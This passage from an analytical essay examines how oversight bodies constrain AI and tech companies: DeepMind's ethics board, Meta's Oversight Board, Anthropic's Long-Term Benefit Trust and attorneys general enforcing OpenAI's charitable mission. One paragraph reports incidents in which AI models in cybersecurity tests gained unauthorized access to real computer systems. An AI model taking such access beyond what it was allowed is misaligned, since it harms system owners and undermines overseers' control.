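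The founders also tried to negotiate a more independent legal structure for the laboratory. In the spring of 2021, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call that this effort was over. Instead, an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story repeated by Fudzilla. The board included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google.

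This happened because the founders had lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company to Google. There was no scandal, and nobody resigned in protest. Before the sale the founders could refuse to sign, but afterwards Google owned the laboratory and paid for its computers. They could threaten little except to leave, and Google would then have kept everything they had wanted to protect.

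Google has since taken more direct control of DeepMind. In August 2026 it ended the separate post of DeepMind chief executive and said Hassabis was taking an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". They were talking about management, not ethics reviews. Still, a laboratory that Google runs more and more directly would find it hard to enforce an old agreement against Google, and outsiders can't help because they have never seen the agreement.

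### What makes Meta's Oversight Board stronger

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when it was facing criticism over the misuse of users' data and its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It now has 21 members, whom Dawn describes as academics, media veterans and civil society figures. Users can appeal to the Board when they think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer cases.

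The founders of Meta's Oversight Board addressed several of the weaknesses that caused the other councils to fail, and Meta could not abolish the Board just by posting a notice online. Members serve fixed terms under their own leadership. Meta funds the Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later. According to the Board, Meta cannot take this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the Board.

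The Board can also decide whether a particular post stays up, and its charter requires Meta to follow those rulings. This is a promise by Meta, not a law, but the company has kept it, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years. Members who disagree with Meta can therefore keep overruling the company and publishing their reasons instead of resigning.

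In September 2026, the Board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. The Board found that the video of the councillor, which Meta had decided to leave up, contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026).

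But a ruling applies to a single post. Meta's policies and software determine what happens to billions of posts, and on policy the Board can only make recommendations. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse. The September decisions came with nine recommendations. Four months earlier, Meta had refused a recommendation to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026).

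### Trump's suspension and the rules of January 2025

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. It then asked the Oversight Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be indefinite, because Facebook's rules provided for no such penalty. The Board gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook settled on two years and let Trump back in early 2023.

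This ruling was the Board's most famous use of its authority, and Facebook complied. But Facebook had asked for the ruling, and the decision was so divisive that the company must have been glad to share the blame. The Board also left the hardest part, deciding how long the suspension should last, to Facebook.

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced new content rules. It replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, comments that users write and rate. It also lifted bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning automatically for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but Meta gave no error rates or examples.

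The Board could not overturn any of this, because Meta was changing its policy, not ruling on a post. In April 2025 the Board used a group of pending cases to criticize the overhaul and made 17 recommendations. In one, it asked Meta to work out how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people, take steps to reduce the harm, and report on progress every six months. In another, it asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate-speech policy.

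At the end of 2025 Meta listed both as "Assessing Feasibility". It said it had considered the risks before making the changes, and that other policies and users' reports would help limit any harm. Both still had that status in June 2026, a year after Meta's first reply. Deleting one word from a policy is not technically difficult, so "feasibility" here presumably means whether Meta wants to do it.

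| | Trump's suspension, 2021 | New content rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who involved the Board | Facebook, which referred the case | The Board, through cases it was already hearing |
| What was at stake | One person's accounts | Rules for all users |
| The Board's power | Binding | Advisory |
| When it acted | About four months after the suspension | About three months after the announcement |
| What the company did | Replaced the indefinite suspension with a two-year one | Kept the main changes and went on "assessing" key recommendations |

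The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because in 2021 the Board mostly agreed with what Facebook had done. Nobody knows whether Facebook would have obeyed an order to restore Trump's account that January. Even so, Meta designed the Board to make binding decisions on individual posts but only advise on the policies behind them, and the 2025 overhaul involved only matters on which the Board could advise.

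### How much advice Meta takes

Defenders of advisory councils can fairly object that a council shouldn't be judged by its power to command. It can delay a decision, tell the public things the company would not, or make good advice harder to ignore. The Oversight Board argues that even a recommendation Meta rejects may draw attention to a problem and lead to a remedy later. Its five-year report says that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations, which would be a high rate for non-binding advice.

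The Board's more detailed count is less favorable. The table shows the position on August 18, 2025, as reported in the Oversight Board's annual report (2026).

| Status of recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
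| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

By this count, the Board could confirm from published information that Meta had fully or partly followed 107 of 315 recommendations, or 34%. Taking Meta's word for another 47 raises the share to 49%. It reaches 77% only if the 89 recommendations still in progress also count, so the advertised 75% seems to include all the recommendations Meta didn't refuse.

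Meta also marks some recommendations complete without showing that it did what the Board asked. After Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook, the Board asked for a survey to establish whether at least 75% of them could continue their work with its replacement. Meta reported improvements to the replacement but did not mention a survey, and marked the recommendation complete. In the Trump case, the Board had asked for figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta marked that recommendation complete in late 2025, more than four years later, and pointed to reports on EU member states that it publishes under EU law.

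Still, a third is up from 29% a year earlier, when the Board could confirm 75 of 261 recommendations. Some of the changes affected many people. After Meta stopped treating the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("down with Khamenei") as a threat, the Board counted 29% more Instagram posts containing it from the same accounts. The Board had also criticized cross-check, a program that gave prominent users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts, which left some harmful posts up for days. Meta later reported a 96% fall in the time it took to resolve most of these reviews. Both figures only compare before with after, and a growing protest movement could account for part of the rise in posts containing the slogan, but the Board very likely made some difference.

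The public also learned a good deal about cross-check from the Board's inquiry, as defenders of advisory councils would expect, but only after a whistleblower had revealed that the program existed. The Board can question Meta in ways no other outsider can, but it relies on Meta to answer. In its five-year report, the Board concedes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

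Meta has sought the Board's advice in advance on at least one large policy. In November 2025 the Board agreed to advise Meta on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. It later told Meta to stagger or delay the launch in some countries until tests showed that the safeguards worked. Meta said in June 2026 that it would partly follow this advice. By September it was planning a trial in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board again warned of risks, according to the German-language report *Meta* (2026). The consultation may have slowed the expansion by some months. It did not cover the United States, where Meta had already introduced Community Notes.

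Meta generally takes advice that helps it do better what it already wants to do. Allowing a protest slogan and clearing a backlog both fit its stated aims. It has been slow to act on advice that would restrain a change its leaders had chosen, or give outsiders numbers to judge it by. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta had removed accounts of No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election there. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The co-chairs recalled that after Brazil's 2022 election they had asked for public measures of how well Meta protects elections. Meta still had none, according to the Oversight Board (2026). If public criticism had made ignoring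 that request harmful to Meta, the company would probably have published some by then.

### Paying for the Board after 2028

The trust protects the money Meta has already given, but the Board also needs future funding from Meta. In 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Sources also told Platformer that Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

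On May 28 the Board announced that Meta had added enough money to the trust to keep the Board running through 2028. Co-chair Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations. The Board did not disclose the amount or say what would happen in 2029.

Platformer linked the cuts to the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure and its shift from human moderators to automated systems. The cuts do not look like retaliation for a particular ruling. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) called the Board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight," and the Board's remit has grown. In 2026 it began to review how Meta disables whole accounts, and on December 2 it took up the case of an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist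 leaders in its profile picture (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

Even without hostility toward the Oversight Board, Meta can shrink it by referring fewer cases and paying less, while still honoring every ruling and leaving the trust alone. Members know this when they decide how hard to press the company. If Meta does stop paying, one option under discussion is for the trust to set up a new body that would do similar work for other platforms. The Board noted in its five-year report that no other platform had yet adopted similar independent oversight.

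## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power to appoint directors

Meta can weaken its Oversight Board by giving it less money and fewer cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is harder to sideline because it elects most of the company's directors. But the directors only supervise the people who make decisions about models, and the trustees never make those decisions themselves.

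### How the trust's power reaches a model

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits. The trustees vote that share to elect and remove Class T directors, who serve alongside the other directors. The full board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. He and his staff decide how to train Anthropic's model, Claude, and when to release new versions.

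If the trustees think a planned release is dangerous, they can advise the company against it and try to persuade the directors. Their last resort is to replace directors with people more likely to stop the release or dismiss the chief executive.

The directors the trust elects don't have to obey it. The trustees can pick someone who shares their concerns and remove that person later, but they cannot tell a director how to vote.

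In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it expected the trust to work mainly through incentives. Executives who knew that most of the board answered to the trust would test models carefully for catastrophic risks, and secure them against foreign governments, before anyone had to intervene.

The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, the company may refuse to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also warn the trust before certain major steps. The forum writer loops, who read the company's charter in October 2026, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

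### Three years to a majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. It replaced the committee with the trust in 2023, before the committee had elected any directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. It was to gain the power to elect a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years.

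The charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The second date therefore depended partly on a board that the trust did not yet control. By one count, Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, but trust-appointed directors did not become a majority until April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The delay may not have been deliberate, since the charter may count money differently and good directors take time to find. Anthropic still met the 2027 deadline with more than a year to spare.

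The company went slowly because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought young companies work better with fewer parties involved in governing them. As a result, the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors during Anthropic's first years of rapid growth.

The majority then lasted only a few weeks, because the seat that fell vacant in May belonged to Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors. It was still empty in late October. For at least five months the board was split three to three, and because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, the three directors the trust had not appointed could win any vote in which each side voted together. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's influence before the offering, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elected a majority.

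### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have chosen their successors ever since. In 2023, the trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that under the final prospectus for the November 2026 share offering, the trustees appoint a new trustee by majority vote after giving advance notice to a committee of the board.

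Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to reevaluate one another often. Short terms also mean that a trustee who falls out with the others can be gone within a year, without anyone needing a reason to remove them.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was appointed in January as two founding trustees left (Anthropic, 2026), but he too had left by late October. The other trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist appointed that month (Kahn, 2026). The fifth seat was vacant.

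None of the four made a career in AI safety. The founding trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This may matter less than it would for OpenAI's committee, because the LTBT has to judge directors rather than models, and Bernanke probably knows more than most safety researchers about making unpopular decisions in an emergency. But the trustees also have to recognize when a director has misjudged a technical risk, and they would need advisers for that.

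Trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. This rule removes an obvious reason to put the share price first, but it gives them no leverage over people who do have a stake. The independent OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman held no equity in the company, and they lost to employees and investors with large stakes.

### The shareholders' failsafe

The 2023 agreements allowed three ways to change the trust's powers:

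- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees could have rewritten the rules with directors of their own choosing.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could act alone. The required share would grow as the trust gained power.

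Anthropic included this failsafe as a compromise. It wanted to stop people from dismantling the trust when the stakes were high, but it also thought nobody was likely to get such a novel design right the first time. Trustees who answered to no owners could turn out to be foolish or captured by an outside group, and a company with no remedy for that would have had trouble raising money.

The trustees have to take the failsafe into account even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth *b* to the mission, and that the trust's future influence is worth *L*. If the trustees think shareholders would abolish the trust with probability *a* before it could prevail, opposing management is worthwhile when

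(1 − *a*)*b* > *aL*, which means *a* < *b*/(*b* + *L*).

If the dispute is worth 20 and the trust's future influence is worth 60 (both invented values), the trustees should give way once the risk of abolition reaches 25%. If the dispute is worth 180, they should fight unless the risk reaches 75%. So the failsafe discourages the trust from fighting over moderate problems much more than over a possible catastrophe, which is roughly what its designers wanted. But moderate disputes are also how trustees would learn whether their powers work.

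Under the same agreements, the company and shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can go to court to enforce the trust, but the public cannot. Most of those who could challenge the trustees for being too passive therefore benefit from that passivity.

### Control after the November 2026 offering

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its new charter gives a single Class F share to a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, and the ordinary Class A shares carry the rest. The Class F share has no economic rights, and new stock cannot dilute it. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, so their total share of the vote is somewhat larger.

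The general vote does not decide who fills the trust's seats, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear. The board now works like this:

| Seats | Who elects the director | Who else must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Shareholders, with a majority for the founders' share | Nobody |
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| One "designated" seat | The trust | The board's nominating committee; if it refuses, employees vote |

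In late October the shareholders' directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.

The trust nominates the director for the designated seat, but the nominating committee can refuse the nomination. The committee can also refuse to let the trust remove that director without cause, meaning without an allegation of misconduct. Either refusal sends the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Employees vote through special Class E stock, which Anthropic does not issue to the co-founders. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders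 ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the plan as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

The founders are likely to control the nominating committee, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to select board candidates but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes. Anthropic qualifies because of the Class F share. So the founders' majority in the general vote, which elects only three directors, also helps them influence a fourth seat.

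It is unclear how much the trust gave up. loops listed no condition in the pre-offering charter on any of the trust's four seats, but warned that an unpublished voting agreement might restrict whom the trust could appoint. If that agreement contained no such restriction, a change that autumn weakened the trust's hold on its majority, and the 2023 rules required either the trustees' consent or a supermajority of shareholders to make it. The trustees probably agreed. If so, this was the most important decision they are known to have made in 2026, and it reduced their own power. They may have thought the new arrangement was worth it because the founders' share also protects Anthropic from a takeover or a revolt by outside investors.

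The offering also changed the failsafe, but how much depends on which votes count toward the supermajority. If the general vote counts, outside shareholders have at most 49.9% and can never reach a supermajority without the founders' share. Together with the founders, they would need about a third of the Class A votes to meet a two-thirds threshold, or about 70% to meet an 85% threshold. Investors would then be less of a threat to the trust than in 2023, and the founders would be more of one.

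If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A shareholders, so a public majority could carry a general vote. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

### If the trust tried to replace the board

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks. The trustees believe its safeguards are inadequate, but the founders and all seven directors, including the four the trust elected, support the release.

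1. The trustees vote to intervene. With only four in office, presumably three have to agree.
2. They look for new directors who understand the problem, have no disqualifying conflicts and will join a board in order to overrule its founders.
3. They remove their three unconditional directors and elect replacements. The founders cannot prevent this. Three directors now oppose the release, and four support it.
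4. They try to remove the designated director without cause. The nominating committee refuses, so the employees vote.
5. If the employees side with the trust, it can fill the seat with an ally and win by four votes to three, provided the committee or the employees accept the new nominee as well. If they side with the committee, the release goes ahead.

The second step could easily take longer than the three weeks available. The trust left Kreps's seat open for at least five months when there was no emergency. It could keep a list of candidates ready, but they would have to agree in advance to a job they might never get.

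An empty designated seat would not help the trust, because the board would then divide three to three. If the old rule on ties still applies, the chief executive would break the tie. A deadlock over the seat therefore favors management, unless management needs a majority to proceed with the release.

The trustees are in a much stronger position if the directors they elected already agree with them. Those directors can immediately outvote the other three, and the founders' share gives no power to remove them. But the trust elects only four of the seven directors, so it needs all four if the other three stay united. If each of the four had an 80% chance of siding with the trustees in a crisis, independently of the others, all four would do so only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the designated director, whom the founders' committee had to accept, had only a 50% chance, the figure would fall to 26%.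 These probabilities are invented, and directors influence one another, but they show how little protection a majority of one provides. The trustees' appointments in quiet years probably matter more than anything they can do in three weeks.

The employee vote could help or hurt. It gives staff a formal say in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's employees settled by threatening to quit. The trustees would have to explain their reasons, and if they won the vote, a walkout would be less likely because employees would know that most of their colleagues supported the decision. With a secret ballot, employees wouldn't have to guess which side would win before deciding what to say in public.

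On the other hand, the voters own stock that might fall in value if the board stopped a release, and they work for the managers who want the release to go ahead. They also likely know the founders far better than the trustees. Trustees who had said nothing to them for years would be unlikely to win a vote on two weeks' notice.

Even a new board majority would have to keep the company going. Zinner puts Anthropic's proceeds from the offering and a private share sale at about $117 billion, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 30. A pause of a few months would not bankrupt the company. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, so the board could not hold back new products for long without renegotiating with suppliers.

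Several of those suppliers are also shareholders. Their Class N shares have no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trustees could usefully ask their own directors the same question.

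### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, is the trust's best-known critic. In 2024 he argued that the public evidence was consistent with a trust "quite subordinate to stockholders". A supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trust, but Anthropic would not say how large a supermajority was needed. Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to make one easy to assemble, and the possibility of being overruled could discourage the trustees from speaking up even if it never happened.

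Stein-Perlman also thought the secrecy itself was a bad sign, because publishing a percentage would do Anthropic almost no harm unless the percentage was embarrassing. He wanted the company to publish the agreement, announce any changes to it, and reveal which directors the trust had elected, but he did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointed several directors whose names are public. Amazon and Google hold shares without general votes, though each owned more than 13% of the company after the offering. The founders have replaced them as the shareholders the trustees most need to worry about. This is an improvement if the founders care more about the mission than Amazon does, but it also makes the trust depend on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to watch.

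The complaint about secrecy held up better. The trust was still operating under undisclosed terms on October 22, 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). loops found no provision in the then-current charter letting shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The prospectus has since explained in some detail how the board works. But the trustees' willingness to oppose management depends on how easily others could strip them of their powers, so outsiders cannot judge the trust without knowing the exact terms for amending it.

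The designers' main reply is that they never promised a finished solution. Morley and colleagues called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". They had good reasons to include a failsafe, but those reasons do not explain why the threshold had to be secret, because a failsafe works just as well when everyone knows what triggers it. Publishing a high threshold would even have strengthened the trustees, since management would have known that it couldn't easily remove them.

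Fried's paper on corporate guardians approaches the trust from the opposite direction. According to Fortune (2026), Fried argues that OpenAI's directors harmed both investors and safety when they tried to remove Altman, and that the restructured OpenAI constrains its guardians little more than before. Fried considers Anthropic's arrangement better because a supermajority of investors has a "kill switch". The OpenAI case shows that overseers can make things worse. But investors could already defeat that board without a formal right to do so, and a kill switch would have saved them only four days.

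One reader of Stein-Perlman's article suspected that most governance structures work poorly in extreme cases, regardless of their written terms, and another distinguished failure "by design" from failure "in practice". The LTBT's design looks adequate if the directors share the trust's concerns, but poor if the trust has to replace them quickly. How it works in practice depends on what the trustees have done with their powers.

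### What the trust did in 2026

The trust's known actions in 2026 were nearly all appointments. It chose new trustees, put Narasimhan on the board and left Kreps's seat open. It presumably also gave private advice, which is part of its job. *The Filing*, a blog post from June, adds that the trust receives regular safety briefings, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. As far as the public record shows, it has never openly opposed management.

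There were several occasions that year when it might have. The first was a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic went to court, and on August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

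Amodei and his managers made those decisions, accepting a serious commercial risk to defend limits they thought were right. Their conduct is evidence about them but not about the trust, because the trust would have had a reason to step in only if they had given way.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards, Time reported. Management argued that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. The trust exists to examine decisions like this one, which loosened a safety commitment during a race for customers, but no trustee objected publicly.

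No trustee published a dissent from the new policy. Of the year's events, this silence is the strongest evidence for the view that the trust goes along with management, but it is inconclusive, since the trustees may have agreed with management's argument or won changes in private. Trust-appointed directors could not have blocked the policy by themselves because they did not become a majority until April, but trustees do not need a majority to publish a dissent.

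On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and by September it had disclosed a fourth. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic changed its security practices and planned an independent review with METR. The incidents raised the question of when the overseers found out, which also came up at OpenAI. It is not publicly known what the trustees heard before July 30 or whether they asked for any of these measures.

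METR also said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If *The Filing* is right about the trust's role in reviewing such reports, the trustees had the authority to ask for a second opinion on this one. Anthropic could show whether they did by publishing who requested each outside review and when.

Finally, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. These measures went further than its filing a month earlier, which Mowshowitz had read as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and there is no public sign that the trust asked for it.

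Trustees may well have pushed for the pause privately, and if they did, the trust was working as Anthropic said it should. But since management announced the delay as its own decision, outsiders can learn little from it about what would happen if trustees and management disagreed. They might disagree in January, if Amodei considers the security work finished and the trustees do not. The trust would need the votes of four directors to keep the training run on hold against a united group of founders, and at the end of October it had three.

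## Who can enforce a company's mission from outside

If Anthropic's trustees let a training run resume against their better judgment, hardly anyone could sue them. The same is true of most oversight bodies. A mission to benefit humanity has billions of intended beneficiaries, but a court will hear a complaint only from someone with standing, the right to bring that complaint. Lawmakers and judges limit who has standing because otherwise anyone with a grievance could burden a charity with lawsuits.

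Few parties have standing to sue over a company's mission, which makes the mission harder to protect in a crisis. If an overseer stands firm, employees can quit and investors can withhold money. An overseer who gives way faces no comparable threat unless someone with standing is willing to sue. A credible outside enforcer would make giving way riskier. It could also help an overseer who wants to resist, because the overseer could tell staff that the law leaves little choice.

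### Who has standing

State attorneys general are the main enforcers of a charity's purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI's charity is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, wherever they are incorporated. Either official can ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused assets or remove directors.

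California law lets a charity's directors sue one another for breach of charitable trust. In *Turner v. Victoria*, decided three months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the state's Supreme Court held that directors who have already sued can continue the case if they lose their seats. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley might therefore have been able to sue before they resigned, although lawyers disagree about how far California's rules govern a Delaware charity. Even if a court had protected their seats, it could not have prevented employees from leaving.

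Donors usually lose any say once they have made a gift, unless they reserved a right to enforce its terms.

Charity regulators have no authority over a public benefit corporation (PBC) as such. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. The Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, so 2% of the company was worth about $17 billion. A listing would therefore let many more people sue, including plenty of employees.

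These shareholders can ask a judge to block a decision or to make the directors compensate the company. They would probably lose if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, as the investors in Delaware's first case on these duties did in July 2026. Most people with $2 million in a company would prefer it to earn more, so they have little reason to sue when directors put profit ahead of the mission. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception because it is a large shareholder with a charitable purpose. But nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to decide whether to sue themselves.

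Everyone else can only ask an attorney general to act. In 2025 a coalition petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI. The petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, asked him to halt the company's restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and move them to nonprofits with independent boards. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. Bonta did not transfer the assets, and the petitioners could not compel him to seek a transfer.

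### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Shareholders can enforce a public benefit only while the company still has one in its charter. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to give up its status as a public benefit corporation by an ordinary majority vote.

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, a form much like Delaware's PBC. In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. By May 2024, xAI had dropped its own benefit status, as CNBC reported more than a year later. No outsider had to approve the change or be told about it, and xAI had no charity or trust above it that might have objected.

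OpenAI could not change its mission so quietly. Under its restructuring agreements, its charity must approve any change to the charter article that states the company's mission, and must warn California's attorney general first.

### Musk's claim to enforce his gift

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In his lawsuit, he claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charity and remove Altman from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk had known this, and that he had sued because he could not control the company.

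On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. As a result, no court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or whether Musk's gifts gave him a right to enforce that purpose.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for donors because a charity can drift from its mission gradually. OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, took increasing investment from Microsoft, and proposed a full separation only in December 2024. A donor who sues at the first step may have no harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the last. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a case, which is longer than private plaintiffs usually get.

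Musk had tried to bring Bonta into the lawsuit. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta argued that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had no valid claim against him. Bonta may have preferred to run his own investigation. Musk also owned a competitor of OpenAI, so joining his suit would have made it easy to dismiss the state's concerns as a business dispute.

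The trial did give other enforcers some evidence. *OpenAI Report Card* uses court documents to describe a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Charity regulators look for deals like this, although owning the shares does not prove that anyone acted improperly. The public might not have heard about the directors' shares without Musk's lawsuit.

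### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The charity would keep shares in it and hire staff to work on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the charity would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. Attorneys general can supervise how a charity uses its powers, so ending the charity's control of the business would also have left them with almost no power over it.

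Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October in response to news that OpenAI wanted to convert. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Bonta's office. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the charity would stay in control. Jennings's office credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign, and SHOOTonline reported that nonprofit groups had taken part in the discussions. But only the attorneys general could plausibly have stopped the transaction on behalf of the public.

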